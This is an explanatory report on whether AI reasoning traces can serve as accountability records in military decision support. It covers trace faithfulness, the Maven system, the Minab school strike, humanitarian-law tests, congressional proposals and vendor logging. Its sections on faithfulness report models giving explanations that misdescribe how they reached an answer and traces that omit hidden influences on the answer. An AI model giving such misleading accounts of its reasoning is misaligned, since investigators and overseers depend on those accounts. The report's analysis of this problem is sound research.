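# Model reasoning traces as accountability records in military decision support

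## Reasoning traces and the military use of language models

A reasoning trace, which researchers also call a chain of thought, is the working a language model writes out before or alongside its answer. Language models are programs that generate text piece by piece, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Many current models write a trace by default, sometimes thousands of words for a single question. Because the trace is ordinary text, a computer can store it with the question and answer.

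Armed forces now build language models into decision-support systems, software that gives military staff information, options or recommendations while a human makes the decision. Some of those decisions later come before an administrative, criminal, parliamentary or international inquiry. Inquiries depend on accountability records, which are kept so that others can later establish who decided what, on what basis, and whether they acted lawfully. A stored reasoning trace seems well suited to this purpose because it dates from the moment of the advice, is in plain language, and reads much like a staff officer's reasons. Whether it gives the actual reasons for the advice depends on how the model generates the text.

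### How a model produces a trace

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It runs all the text so far through a fixed series of numerical operations and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the end of the text. The process then repeats on the longer text, so an answer of 300 tokens takes 300 passes. The same loop produces both the trace and the answer, typically separated by a marker in the text.

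Writing out intermediate steps helps a language model because it can do only a limited amount of computation in each pass, and each pass produces one token. A model that must answer in its first token has one pass to find the answer. If it writes intermediate results first, it gets many more passes, and the later ones can use those results. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a right triangle whose shorter sides measure 5 and 12 cm. Asked for the perimeter, a model will typically break the problem into easy steps. It squares the two sides, adds 25 and 144 to get 169, takes the square root to get 13, and then adds the three sides to get 30 cm.

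The trace affects the model's answer at least some of the time. But it leaves out the numerical operations inside each pass, recording which tokens the software picked but not why they were probable. The model also has no separate memory of producing the trace. Engineers can stop a model, edit its trace and restart it. According to Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an explainer by the computer scientist Alona Fyshe, the restarted model cannot tell the edited trace from its own.

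Users first got models to write out this kind of working by giving an instruction such as "think step by step". Reasoning models do this without being asked because their developers trained them to. In outline, a model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, and developers then often train it on worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check. The program scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of text that led to high scores more likely.

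In the basic version of this recipe, the score depends only on the final answer, so a trace that misdescribes the computation is not penalized if the answer is right. Developers can also reward tidy or readable working, but a readable trace is not necessarily accurate.

### Raw trace, trace summary and after-the-fact explanation

Suppose a logistics officer asks a model which of two routes a supply convoy should take. The northern road is 40 km long and crosses an old bridge. The southern road is 65 km long and runs through a market town. The officer pastes in a bridge survey, the weights of the trucks and the previous day's planning notes, in which the commander remarked that the southern road looked better.

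The raw trace is the reasoning text exactly as the model generated it. Here the model might write that the northern route is shorter, that the survey rates the bridge at 30 tonnes and the loaded trucks weigh 34, and that splitting the loads would add two hours. It might then write that the southern town holds its market on Thursdays, that tomorrow is Thursday, and that starting before six would avoid the crowd, and finally choose the southern route.

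Many products never show the user that text. They show a trace summary, a shortened or rewritten version that may come from a second model. The officer might read only that the system compared distance and bridge capacity and chose the southern route because the trucks exceed the bridge's limit. This summary is accurate, but it omits the market and the early start, which an investigator would want to see if the convoy injured someone in the town at noon.

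An after-the-fact explanation is the text a model generates when someone asks why it gave an earlier answer. That evening, the officer asks why the model preferred the southern road. The model's reply is that the bridge was too weak and the southern road offers better cover from the air, but the raw trace does not mention cover from the air. The model has run again and generated a likely reply to a "why" question, based on whatever text is still in the conversation. Some products remove the raw trace from the conversation before the next question.

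A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the process it used, as in an arithmetic example that Barez and colleagues take from Lindsey and colleagues. Researchers examined the internal features active in Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. It relied partly on something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying.

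A file labelled "model reasoning" could contain any of these texts, and an investigator needs to know which. In the convoy example, none of them includes the commander's remark, even though it may have determined the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace correctly describes what caused the model's answer. Plausibility is how convincing the trace is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. The convoy trace is highly plausible because its figures are right and an experienced officer would probably accept its argument. But if the model would have chosen the north without the commander's remark, the trace is unfaithful, and even careful reading won't reveal this. Experiments that plant a cue in the prompt have found that traces often omit the cue's influence.

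Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation more strictly, as a correct "causal abstraction" of the computation. Such an explanation need not describe every internal operation, but it must identify the causally important factors and correctly describe how they relate. They divide this requirement into four criteria.

- Causal relevance: each step has to matter to the answer. If the model still recommends the south after someone changes "the bridge cannot carry the trucks" to "the bridge can carry the trucks", the bridge step was irrelevant.
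- Causal dependence: the conclusion has to come from the stated reasoning and not from something beside it. In the triangle problem, a prompt might include the false sum "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm", and a model might then copy 32 as its result without mentioning where it came from.
- Completeness: the trace has to disclose every critical cause. If the bridge and the commander's remark both pushed the model towards the south, a trace that covers only the bridge is incomplete.
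- Soundness: the steps have to follow proper standards of reasoning, such as logic or legal constraints. A trace that puts the limit at 30 tonnes and the trucks at 34, and concludes that the trucks may cross, is unsound.

The paper treats the four criteria as jointly necessary, but it also concedes that faithfulness does not strictly require soundness, since a model can itself reason badly. That concession matters more to an inquiry than the list does, because a trace that accurately exposed a bad inference behind a bad recommendation would be about the most useful document an investigator could find. It seems better to treat soundness as a test of the advice, and relevance, dependence and completeness as tests of whether the trace explains that advice.

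Specialists also confuse plausibility with faithfulness. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought methods from April 2024 to June 2025 and estimated that 21.7% based a central claim on the trace being a true account of the model's computation. Among papers on autonomous systems, the estimate was 14 of 37. A language model classified the papers from excerpts, so the figures are rough. A duty officer on a night shift is unlikely to be more careful than people who work with traces professionally.

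### Where language models already advise militaries

The best-documented case is the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that Palantir builds for the US Department of Defense. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes its use in Operation Epic Fury, the US air and missile campaign that began on 28 February 2026. Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It identified the unit best placed to strike a given target and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions.

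Much of this work does not use language models. Project Maven began in 2017 as an effort to sort drone footage with computer vision, and an image classifier that flags a vehicle produces no reasoning trace. Language models were added in late 2024, when, according to Klare, Claude was merged with Maven. Commanders could then use the combined system to list targets by type, rank them by strategic importance, and produce new lists from damage reports within minutes of a strike. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) also cites a Wall Street Journal report that US forces used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

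Officials have confirmed the use of AI in the Iran campaign but have said little about how it worked. On 11 March Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that American forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data in seconds so that leaders could decide faster than the enemy. His description could fit language models, image classifiers or both.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, gave a more specific statement in a sworn declaration in June. He credited a government version of Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, with enabling US forces to use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours. *Pentagon AI chief*, a report for The Hill (Fields, 2026), quotes his list of what the model supports, which includes planning workflows, writing and synthesizing reports, logistics forecasting, and analysis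 of adversary positions. These are ordinary staff tasks, and the convoy question would fit among them.

The declaration needs some care as evidence because the Justice Department filed it to help defeat a lawsuit over a power plant that supplies xAI's data centers. Stanley therefore had a strong reason to stress how much the military depends on Grok. Terrill (2026) notes in *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* that Stanley did not explain how operators used the model in combat, which leaves open whether anyone saw a trace, or whether one exists for any of those 2,000 targets. Stanley did say that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens a day on the top-secret network, or up to six million pages. If even a small fraction of that is reasoning text, nobody is reading most of it at the time, and an investigator may well be the first person to read it closely.

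The models behind Maven have also changed. Anthropic wanted contract terms barring the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. According to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), the under secretary Emil Michael said by September that all Maven work had moved to other models "months ago" and that users had been comparing newer versions of ChatGPT with Grok. Models from three developers have therefore served the same system in under two years. An investigator with a trace from Maven must first establish which model produced it, because a finding about the faithfulness of one model's traces may not hold for another's.

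Use of the Maven Smart System is growing quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) gives a Pentagon official's count of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, and *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports a further expansion of licences from 1 October. Over the same period, it has become harder for outsiders to see who is responsible for Maven. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon has renamed the office that runs Maven the Super Intelligence Office, and that Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm in November who directs the Maven program.

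The Pentagon has a separate portal for unclassified work, GenAI.mil, which it intends for more than three million personnel. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the portal's military version of ChatGPT as a tool for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration.

Outside the United States, militaries are mostly testing and buying AI tools. NATO personnel began training on their own version of Maven in August 2025. France is building an alternative, Arcadia, with Mistral AI and other companies, and the French Army has its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier, according to *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026). Arcadia has already featured in exercises, but it will enter service no earlier than the end of 2027, according to *« Je pense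 qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »* (Lausson, 2026). The French defence ministry is also working with Mistral on planning naval missions, according to *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »* (Thierry, 2026). Germany is evaluating 30 AI tools for battlefield decisions and hopes for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027, though *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (The Straits Times, 2026) does not specify how many of them use language models.

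The evidence for China consists of procurement notices. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) summarizes a US congressional report on them. In January 2026 the Chinese military sought servers for an "intelligent command information system", on which developers could work with two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek. The report identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. Qwen and DeepSeek are open-weight models, so a military can download them and run them on its own machines. It can then capture the raw trace directly, whereas a customer of a hosted commercial model may receive only a summary.

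### The question for an inquiry

Just Security warns that officers may receive recommendations without understanding how a system generated them, which makes it harder to evaluate the advice beforehand and to reconstruct the decision afterwards. After a strike like the one on a school in Minab, where AI's role remains unclear, there is intense pressure to produce an explanation, and a stored trace provides a ready one. A military can keep a trace as one piece of evidence about what the system produced and what staff had in front of them, or as the document an inquiry uses to learn why the system recommended what it did. The second use assumes that the trace is faithful, which raises the question of whether armed forces should keep traces for that purpose.

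## What an inquiry into military advice must establish

When a military decision goes wrong, investigators mostly question people about what the commander knew, what the commander should have known, and which precautions were feasible at the time. If staff or software advised the commander, investigators also ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the advice. Lawyers developed these questions for human decision-makers, and a reasoning trace is useful to an inquiry only so far as it helps answer them.

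### The legal tests

The main rules on precautions are in article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under the article, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective, and take feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to minimize harm to civilians. They may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the military advantage. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Under article 52, a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school, is presumed to be civilian in cases of doubt.

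The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. Human Rights Watch (2026) nonetheless holds the US campaign in Iran to the protocol's duties to verify targets and cancel mistaken attacks, because these duties are also customary law, which binds states that have not joined the protocol.

When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol, it declared that it understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including military ones. An inquiry therefore has to reconstruct the options that staff had. Checking a recent satellite image was feasible if the image was on their own network and the strike could wait an hour. If the image was on a network they could not reach, the failure probably lies with whoever left the two networks unconnected.

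Investigators also have to judge the decision without hindsight. The usual authority is the Hostages case of 1948, in which an American tribunal at Nuremberg tried German generals. One of them, Lothar Rendulic, had ordered the destruction of homes and infrastructure across the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944 because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. The pursuit never came, and the tribunal thought in retrospect that the destruction had been unnecessary. It still acquitted Rendulic on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could have led him honestly to conclude that the destruction was necessary. It convicted him on other charges.

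Under the Rendulic ruling alone, a commander could benefit from knowing little. Later courts added an objective element, now known as the reasonable-commander test. In the Galić case of 2003, which concerned the siege of Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia tribunal asked whether a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Under that test, a warning in an unopened file can count against a commander who had good reason and enough time to open it.

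Under the doctrine of command responsibility, set out in article 28 of the International Criminal Court's Rome Statute, military commanders can be guilty of crimes that their forces commit. The prosecution must show that the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable measures to prevent them, stop them or report them for prosecution. Because the article concerns knowledge of subordinates' crimes, it does not make every mistaken strike a crime by the commander. A language model is not a subordinate, since it is not a person and cannot commit a war crime. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court.

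For the war crime of attacking civilians, the commander's state of mind is often decisive. The Rome Statute requires an intentional attack on civilians. Additional Protocol I uses the word "wilfully", which the commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) takes to include recklessness but not ordinary negligence. A commander who never saw a warning about a target may have been negligent, whereas one who read it, understood the risk and went ahead anyway may have been reckless. A log of who opened the message may be enough to distinguish the two cases.

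States must also look for this evidence. The Geneva Conventions require them to search for people suspected of grave breaches, and the ICRC's study of customary law finds a broader duty to investigate war crimes that a state's own forces may have committed. Administrative inquiries often go further, because a military wants to correct failures that no court would punish.

### How a model's reasons become relevant

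These tests concern the people who planned, approved or supervised an action and the information they had, not why a machine produced its output. A trace can still be important evidence of that information.

Suppose the convoy in the earlier example left late and injured someone at the market, which appeared in the raw trace but not in the officer's summary. The summary would help show what the officer knew. The raw trace would show that the system had generated a relevant warning, and the product's settings would show whether the officer could have opened the trace. An inquiry could then ask whether a reasonable officer would have opened it.

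All of this holds even if the trace was unfaithful. The market warning may not have affected the model's choice of route, but an inquiry can still ask whether the officer had access to it. As evidence of what people knew, a trace works much like a memo from an adviser whose private motives nobody can check.

Investigators would have to judge whether the officer's reliance on the recommendation was reasonable mostly from evidence other than the trace. They would want to know how the system performed in testing, what limits the developer disclosed, how the officer was trained, how much time the officer had to check the recommendation, and whether any contrary information should have prompted a second look. A persuasive trace might help explain why the officer trusted the recommendation, but it would not prove that the trust was justified.

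Human reasons and machine reasons become harder to separate as the human does less. Just Security notes reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran campaign, about ten times as many as they could process before Maven. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Many reviewers can work in parallel, and staff may have prepared targets months earlier, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each. But if an officer approved recommendations at that rate with no other preparation, the officer's honest reason for approving most of them would be that the system had recommended them, and the considerations behind the choice of targets would be inside the system.

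Even then, the legal questions would be about people: who decided that approval at such speed was acceptable, and what they knew about the system's errors. To establish what they knew, an inquiry may need to find out what caused the recommendations, and a military that wants to prevent the next error certainly needs to. A trace helps with this only if it faithfully reflects those causes.

### Traceability in official policy

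Western defence ministries promised some form of traceability before reasoning models became common. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which is that AI be "traceable". This principle requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology and calls for transparent, auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation.

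NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle of "explainability and traceability", under which AI applications should be appropriately understandable and transparent, including through review methods, sources and procedures. The United Kingdom's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of AI systems and their outputs, and requires designers to include mechanisms for achieving it. JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI, turns the British principles into instructions for defence teams.

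All three principles use some version of the word "appropriate", which leaves each ministry room to decide how much understanding is enough. Their use of "traceability" is closer to the supply-chain sense, in which an inspector can follow a product back to its source, and none of them defines it as keeping a model's written reasoning. For a military recommendation, that would mean tracing the output to particular documents, images and software versions. A system could store every reasoning trace and still fail this requirement if nobody could tell which satellite image the model had received.

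In its 2019 position paper on AI and machine learning in armed conflict, the ICRC treats these systems as tools that should support human decision-makers without replacing them. It also identifies a lack of explainability as a problem for people who must apply the law. According to Just Security, non-governmental organizations fear that the pace of AI-enabled operations may prevent forces from taking all feasible precautions. If so, even a complete archive would only show which checks people had no time to make.

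### The 2026 proposals in Congress

Several US senators introduced separate bills in May and June 2026 to turn some of these principles into law, before work on the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. Three of the bills directly concern records, according to Just Security.

- Senator Mark Kelly's bill requires the department to retain records relating to targeting decisions.
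- Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill requires documentation and audit mechanisms for high-consequence uses of AI. It also requires systems to send uncertain or anomalous outputs for further human review.
- Senator Adam Schiff's bill requires a named commander to be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements. Systems would have to distinguish human actions from machine actions, and the department would keep repositories of incidents and failures.

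Schiff's requirement to distinguish human from machine actions would help an inquiry a great deal. A target list may pass through several analysts and several programs before it reaches a commander. Without a record of who or what made each change, investigators may be unable to tell whether a model added an entry or only reformatted it.

Section 1647 of the Senate's defence bill covers autonomous weapons and military AI used in targeting. The Senate Armed Services Committee based much of the text on a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The framework would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). It would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses.

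The phrase "data and logic" is the closest these proposals come to requiring reasoning traces. The meaning of "data" is fairly clear. The meaning of "logic" is also clear for a conventional program, because an engineer can point to the rule that moved a target up the list, but a language model has no such rule to point to. If the final law leaves "logic" undefined, a contractor could store the raw trace and claim compliance, whether or not the trace was faithful.

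A different weakness of the incident repository is that it could exclude harm that occurs when software works as intended. Suppose a system retrieves an old intelligence record as designed, and a strike based on that record kills civilians. The software has not failed in the ordinary sense or behaved in an unintended way, so whoever runs the repository could reasonably leave the case out. Just Security makes a similar criticism of the Senate proposals generally, finding that their safeguards are better suited to detecting system failures than to understanding how civilians come to harm.

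The House version is less prescriptive, but it explicitly covers decision support. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to add requirements for auditability, traceability and accountability to Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. The intended scope, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, includes systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about using force. It also includes operational planning and target development. Section 1502 would create a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities.

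Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute told the magazine that it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reaches such a decision. If he is right, the Pentagon could meet a requirement to make inputs, outputs and human approvals auditable long before it could meet one for the model's reasons. Section 1524 would leave the detailed rules to the department.

Just Security's most important objection is that the Senate bills specify little about what the military must keep to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision. It also finds that the bills do not address investigations after AI has contributed to civilian harm. Under a general duty to retain "records relating to targeting decisions", one unit might save the prompt, the source documents, the model version and the full output, while another might save only the approved target and the commander's signature. Both could plausibly claim to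 have obeyed the law, but only the first unit's records would give an investigator enough to test the advice.

Congress has not published a final text that settles these points. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) was still addressing the armed services committees of both chambers on 6 October. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists the House bill and its supporting documents but no version agreed with the Senate. Negotiators can change or drop any of these sections before a compromise bill passes, typically in December or January.

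### The strike on the school in Minab

These bills gained much of their urgency from a strike on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran. At least two missiles, allegedly American, hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and an adjacent pharmacy in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. The school stood beside a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been part of the same compound.

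The Pentagon has not published its investigation. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists, and some of those reports are available only through other outlets' summaries. Satellite images and video confirm parts of the account. The failures are therefore described here as reported, and the official findings may differ.

#### The database entry and the analyst's note

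The New York Times (2026) reported in March that the Defense Intelligence Agency had given US Central Command data that coded the school building as a military target. Central Command, which ran the campaign, used the agency's outdated data to create the strike coordinates. Yet satellite images showed that the school had been fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers were gone, and the building had three public entrances and pink and blue walls.

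The phrase "outdated intelligence" makes the age of the evidence sound clearer than it is. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* infers that the compound entered the database well over ten years ago. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites the Times's claim that the imagery was seven years old. Both could be true, because analysts can attach a newer image to an older entry. But an image from about 2019 should already have shown the fence and the playground. If the imagery was seven years old, the military had a picture of a school labeled as a military site, and the picture's age does not explain the mistake.

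According to the Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarizes, at least one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in 2019 in a digital intelligence tool with no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards, but nobody corrected the entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office flagged long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

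#### The warnings and the missing checks

Commanders may also have received a direct warning. *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre* (Reed, 2026) relays a CNN report in which three sources said senior officials received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". According to The New Arab, the alerts appeared inside the platform that staff used to develop targets. Two sources told Cohen (*US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*) that commanders went ahead for the sake of "expediency" as they rushed to supply targets at the start of the war.

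If these accounts are accurate, the warnings are probably the most important evidence in the case, because they bear on what commanders knew and suggest that another check was available. An inquiry would still need to see their wording, because a commander would learn much less from a general notice attached to thousands of entries than from a specific alert about the Minab compound.

US doctrine also provides for target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the underlying intelligence. The Decoder reports that Central Command reviewed targets before the campaign, but that it is unclear whether anyone started vetting. According to people familiar with targeting quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), human reviewers would normally have looked at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had noticed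 an anomaly, they could have asked for computer vision software to compare old and new images. It is not clear whether they did.

#### The disputed role of AI

Later reports described a larger role for AI. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese state television summary of American reporting from September, says that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and that some had expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on potential targets. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

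This disagreement affects whether it was reasonable for staff to rely on Maven to check the age of its data. If the training materials said it did, their expectation was understandable and the fault may lie with whoever wrote the materials. If the documentation said it did not, commanders should have arranged another check. The reported warnings complicate this, because staff who had read that the intelligence needed re-vetting had little reason to assume that the software had already re-vetted it.

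None of this establishes that a language model chose the school. Albergotti's sources said the compound was probably a deliberate target that human analysts had placed on a list compiled over decades. They described Claude's role in Maven as scanning and summarizing documents. Officials told The New York Times that Claude does not directly create targets and that new technology was an unlikely cause of the error. The Decoder, by contrast, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but even if that figure is correct, it does not show that the school was one of them.

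The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, makes a stronger claim than the article itself. The article summarizes a Bloomberg investigation that listed over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old imagery and staffing cuts, including cuts to the Pentagon's civilian-protection office. An analysis in Lawfare likewise blames the Pentagon as an institution, which had abandoned practices meant to prevent this kind of error.

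Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) offers a way to reconcile much of this. It argues that AI carried the faulty intelligence into operational decisions at great speed, leaving fewer opportunities to verify it, but did not necessarily create it. That fits reports of haste, although nobody has shown publicly how long staff spent on this target or which software they used to review it.

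#### Which records would show what happened

The table matches each reported failure with the records most likely to reveal it.

| Reported failure | Records that would reveal it | Could a reasoning trace reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| The database labelled the school a military target | The entry's edit history and the dates of its images | Only if a model read the entry, and the stored input would be better evidence |
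| The analyst's 2019 note never reached the target database | The note itself, the other tool's log and a list of connections between systems | No, because a model cannot use a note it never received |
| Commanders bypassed warnings about old intelligence | The alerts, a log of who opened them, approval records and interviews | It might show that a model repeated a warning, but not why a commander went ahead |
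| Staff may have skipped optional vetting | Vetting requests and results, or a gap where they should be | No |
| Some staff expected Maven to flag stale data | Specifications, training materials, the contract and interviews | It might show whether a model mentioned the data's age, but not what staff expected |
| The Pentagon cut civilian-protection staff | Staffing records and budgets | No |

To settle the dispute over AI's role, investigators would need usage logs showing whether a language model processed the Minab file, which model it was, and what it received and returned. A surviving trace about the compound would prove that a model had been involved. If investigators found no trace, a model might still have been involved, because the system might not have stored one.

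Suppose a model had summarized the compound's file and its trace described the site as an active naval facility. An investigator might take this for independent confirmation, even though the model had only repeated the database label. If the trace also mentioned that the imagery was old, but the summary shown to staff did not, the trace would be valuable evidence of a warning that never reached them. If the trace did not mention the date, the investigator could not tell from it whether the model had disregarded the date or never received it, but could find out by checking the stored input.

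#### The unpublished report

The military opened a formal investigation in March, with interviews of planners, commanders and the people who fired, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). The investigating officer reportedly gave Central Command a first version of the report in April. Sources told Cohen that by July the command had restricted the interview material to a handful of officers. Nobody had ordered the usual third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A US official countered that the independent investigation was meant to replace that stage.

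Lawmakers publicly demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had aimed a Tomahawk missile at the school and had committed a war crime (YAC News, 2026, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*). The Pentagon still withheld its own report. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) cites Bloomberg's report that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff it would not be published until after 3 November at the earliest, although it had been nearly finished for months.

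## What is recorded and what is kept

Military staff usually use a language model through a platform such as Maven, which one company builds using another company's model. The platform assembles the text that goes to the model, receives the reply and displays some of it. A full log of one recommendation therefore includes the user's question, the text sent to the model, the whole reply and the part that was displayed. No single organization necessarily holds all of it.

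### From the officer's question to the archive

In the convoy example, the officer types a question about two roads. The platform puts its standing instructions before the question and attaches the bridge survey and the planning notes. It may also let the model query other software, for example to look up the town's market days. The model generates a trace and an answer, the platform displays part of that text, and the officer orders the convoy south. A well-designed platform could record ten things during this process.

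| Item | What it could show about the convoy | Who can normally store it |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | Whether the platform told the model to favour short routes or brief answers | The platform contractor, and the military if its contract allows |
| The user's question | Whether the wording leaned towards one road | Contractor and military |
| Retrieved documents | That the model received the commander's remark, and the date of the bridge survey | Contractor and military |
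| Tool calls, the model's requests to other software | That the model looked up market days, and what came back | Contractor and military |
| Model version and settings | Which model answered and how much reasoning the platform requested | Contractor and military |
| Raw trace | The market warning and the advice to start early | Whoever runs the model, which often excludes the customer |
| Trace summary | Only the distances and the bridge's weight limit | Contractor and military, if the platform requested a summary |
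| Final answer | The recommendation to go south | Contractor and military |
| What the screen showed | Whether the officer had to open a separate panel to see any reasoning | Contractor and military, if the platform logs its display |
| The human's action | Who approved the route, when, and with what departure time | The military |

Ordinary office software leaves a similar trail. Jones Walker, a law firm, lists prompts, retrieved sources, outputs, system logs and metadata among the by-products of a corporate AI assistant, and warns that much of this material is designed to be temporary or ends up somewhere the organization did not expect. What the screen showed bears most directly on what the officer knew, but it is probably the easiest item to lose, because software normally logs the text it sends and not the part a user scrolled to.

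The system instructions are hard to capture in full because the model may receive text that nobody at the platform wrote. *what is reasoning*, a software developer's explainer, describes a program for running the Chinese model DeepSeek. When a user selects the highest reasoning setting, the program inserts an instruction to reason at the "absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted". A log of only the officer's question and the platform's instructions would omit that line, which could change both the trace and the advice.

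### Who holds the logs

A customer's request to a commercial model over the internet passes through servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. On a classified network, the model runs on machines that the developer's staff generally cannot reach. The Palantir platform that first made Claude available on such networks was cleared up to the "secret" level, according to Scientific American.

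*Anthropic CEO Doesn’t Know If Claude Used in Iran School Strike* (Manson and Chang, 2026) reports an interview for Bloomberg's programme *The Circuit* in which Chang asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether Claude had played a role in the strike on the school in Minab. Amodei replied that Anthropic had no access and that "we don’t know exactly how these models were used". He still thought the military had obeyed the company's principle that a human makes the final decision. Without access to the logs, he could only have based that belief on what others had said or on his understanding of how the military works.

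Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company had already told a federal appeals court in April that it had no visibility into its models, and no way to shut them down, once the Pentagon deployed them. Both this statement and the one in the interview served the company's interests. In court it was contesting the claim that it might interfere with military systems, and in the interview it was answering for a strike that killed children. But the two accounts are consistent with each other and with how a closed network operates.

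Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) calls for the Pentagon's investigation to cover the use of AI. If Anthropic is right about its access, investigators would have to get the logs from the military or Palantir. The military is investigating itself, and Palantir is in dispute with some of its users over what Maven should have flagged.

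Retention settings can remove the developer's copy even on an unclassified service. OpenAI offers business customers a mode called Zero Data Retention, in which its service returns the model's reasoning in encrypted form for the customer to keep, so that a conversation can continue without stored responses. A military has good reason to choose such a mode to protect its secrets, but an investigator would then have no outside copy to compare with the military's own. A defence contract can also set its own terms, so a government customer's settings may differ from those in the public documentation.

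### Which models release the raw trace

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all withhold the raw trace from customers of their standard services. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, no setting returns it. Customers can request a summary, but the newest Claude models, including Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, return an empty field by default. If a platform's engineers never changed that default, its archive could hold thousands of recommendations without any recorded reasoning. Asking Claude to include its reasoning in the answer may not work, because the service can refuse such requests on several models.

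Each reply comes with an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. The customer's software sends this copy back in the next exchange so the model can continue from its earlier work. Anthropic's servers can decrypt the copy but the customer cannot, so a military archive could keep it for decades without its own staff being able to read it.

OpenAI's arrangement is similar. Its service returns a summary of the reasoning only on request, and it also returns an exact count of the reasoning tokens. That count is worth storing because, if the model used 12,000 tokens and the summary is 150 words long, an investigator at least knows that the summary leaves out most of the text.

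Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted signature that always accompanies the reasoning of its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models, and an optional summary that may be empty. Google Cloud's enterprise documentation, *Thinking*, first describes what users see in its Agent Studio tool as the "full thinking process" and later as a summary. A records officer who relied on the first description could file a summary as the raw trace.

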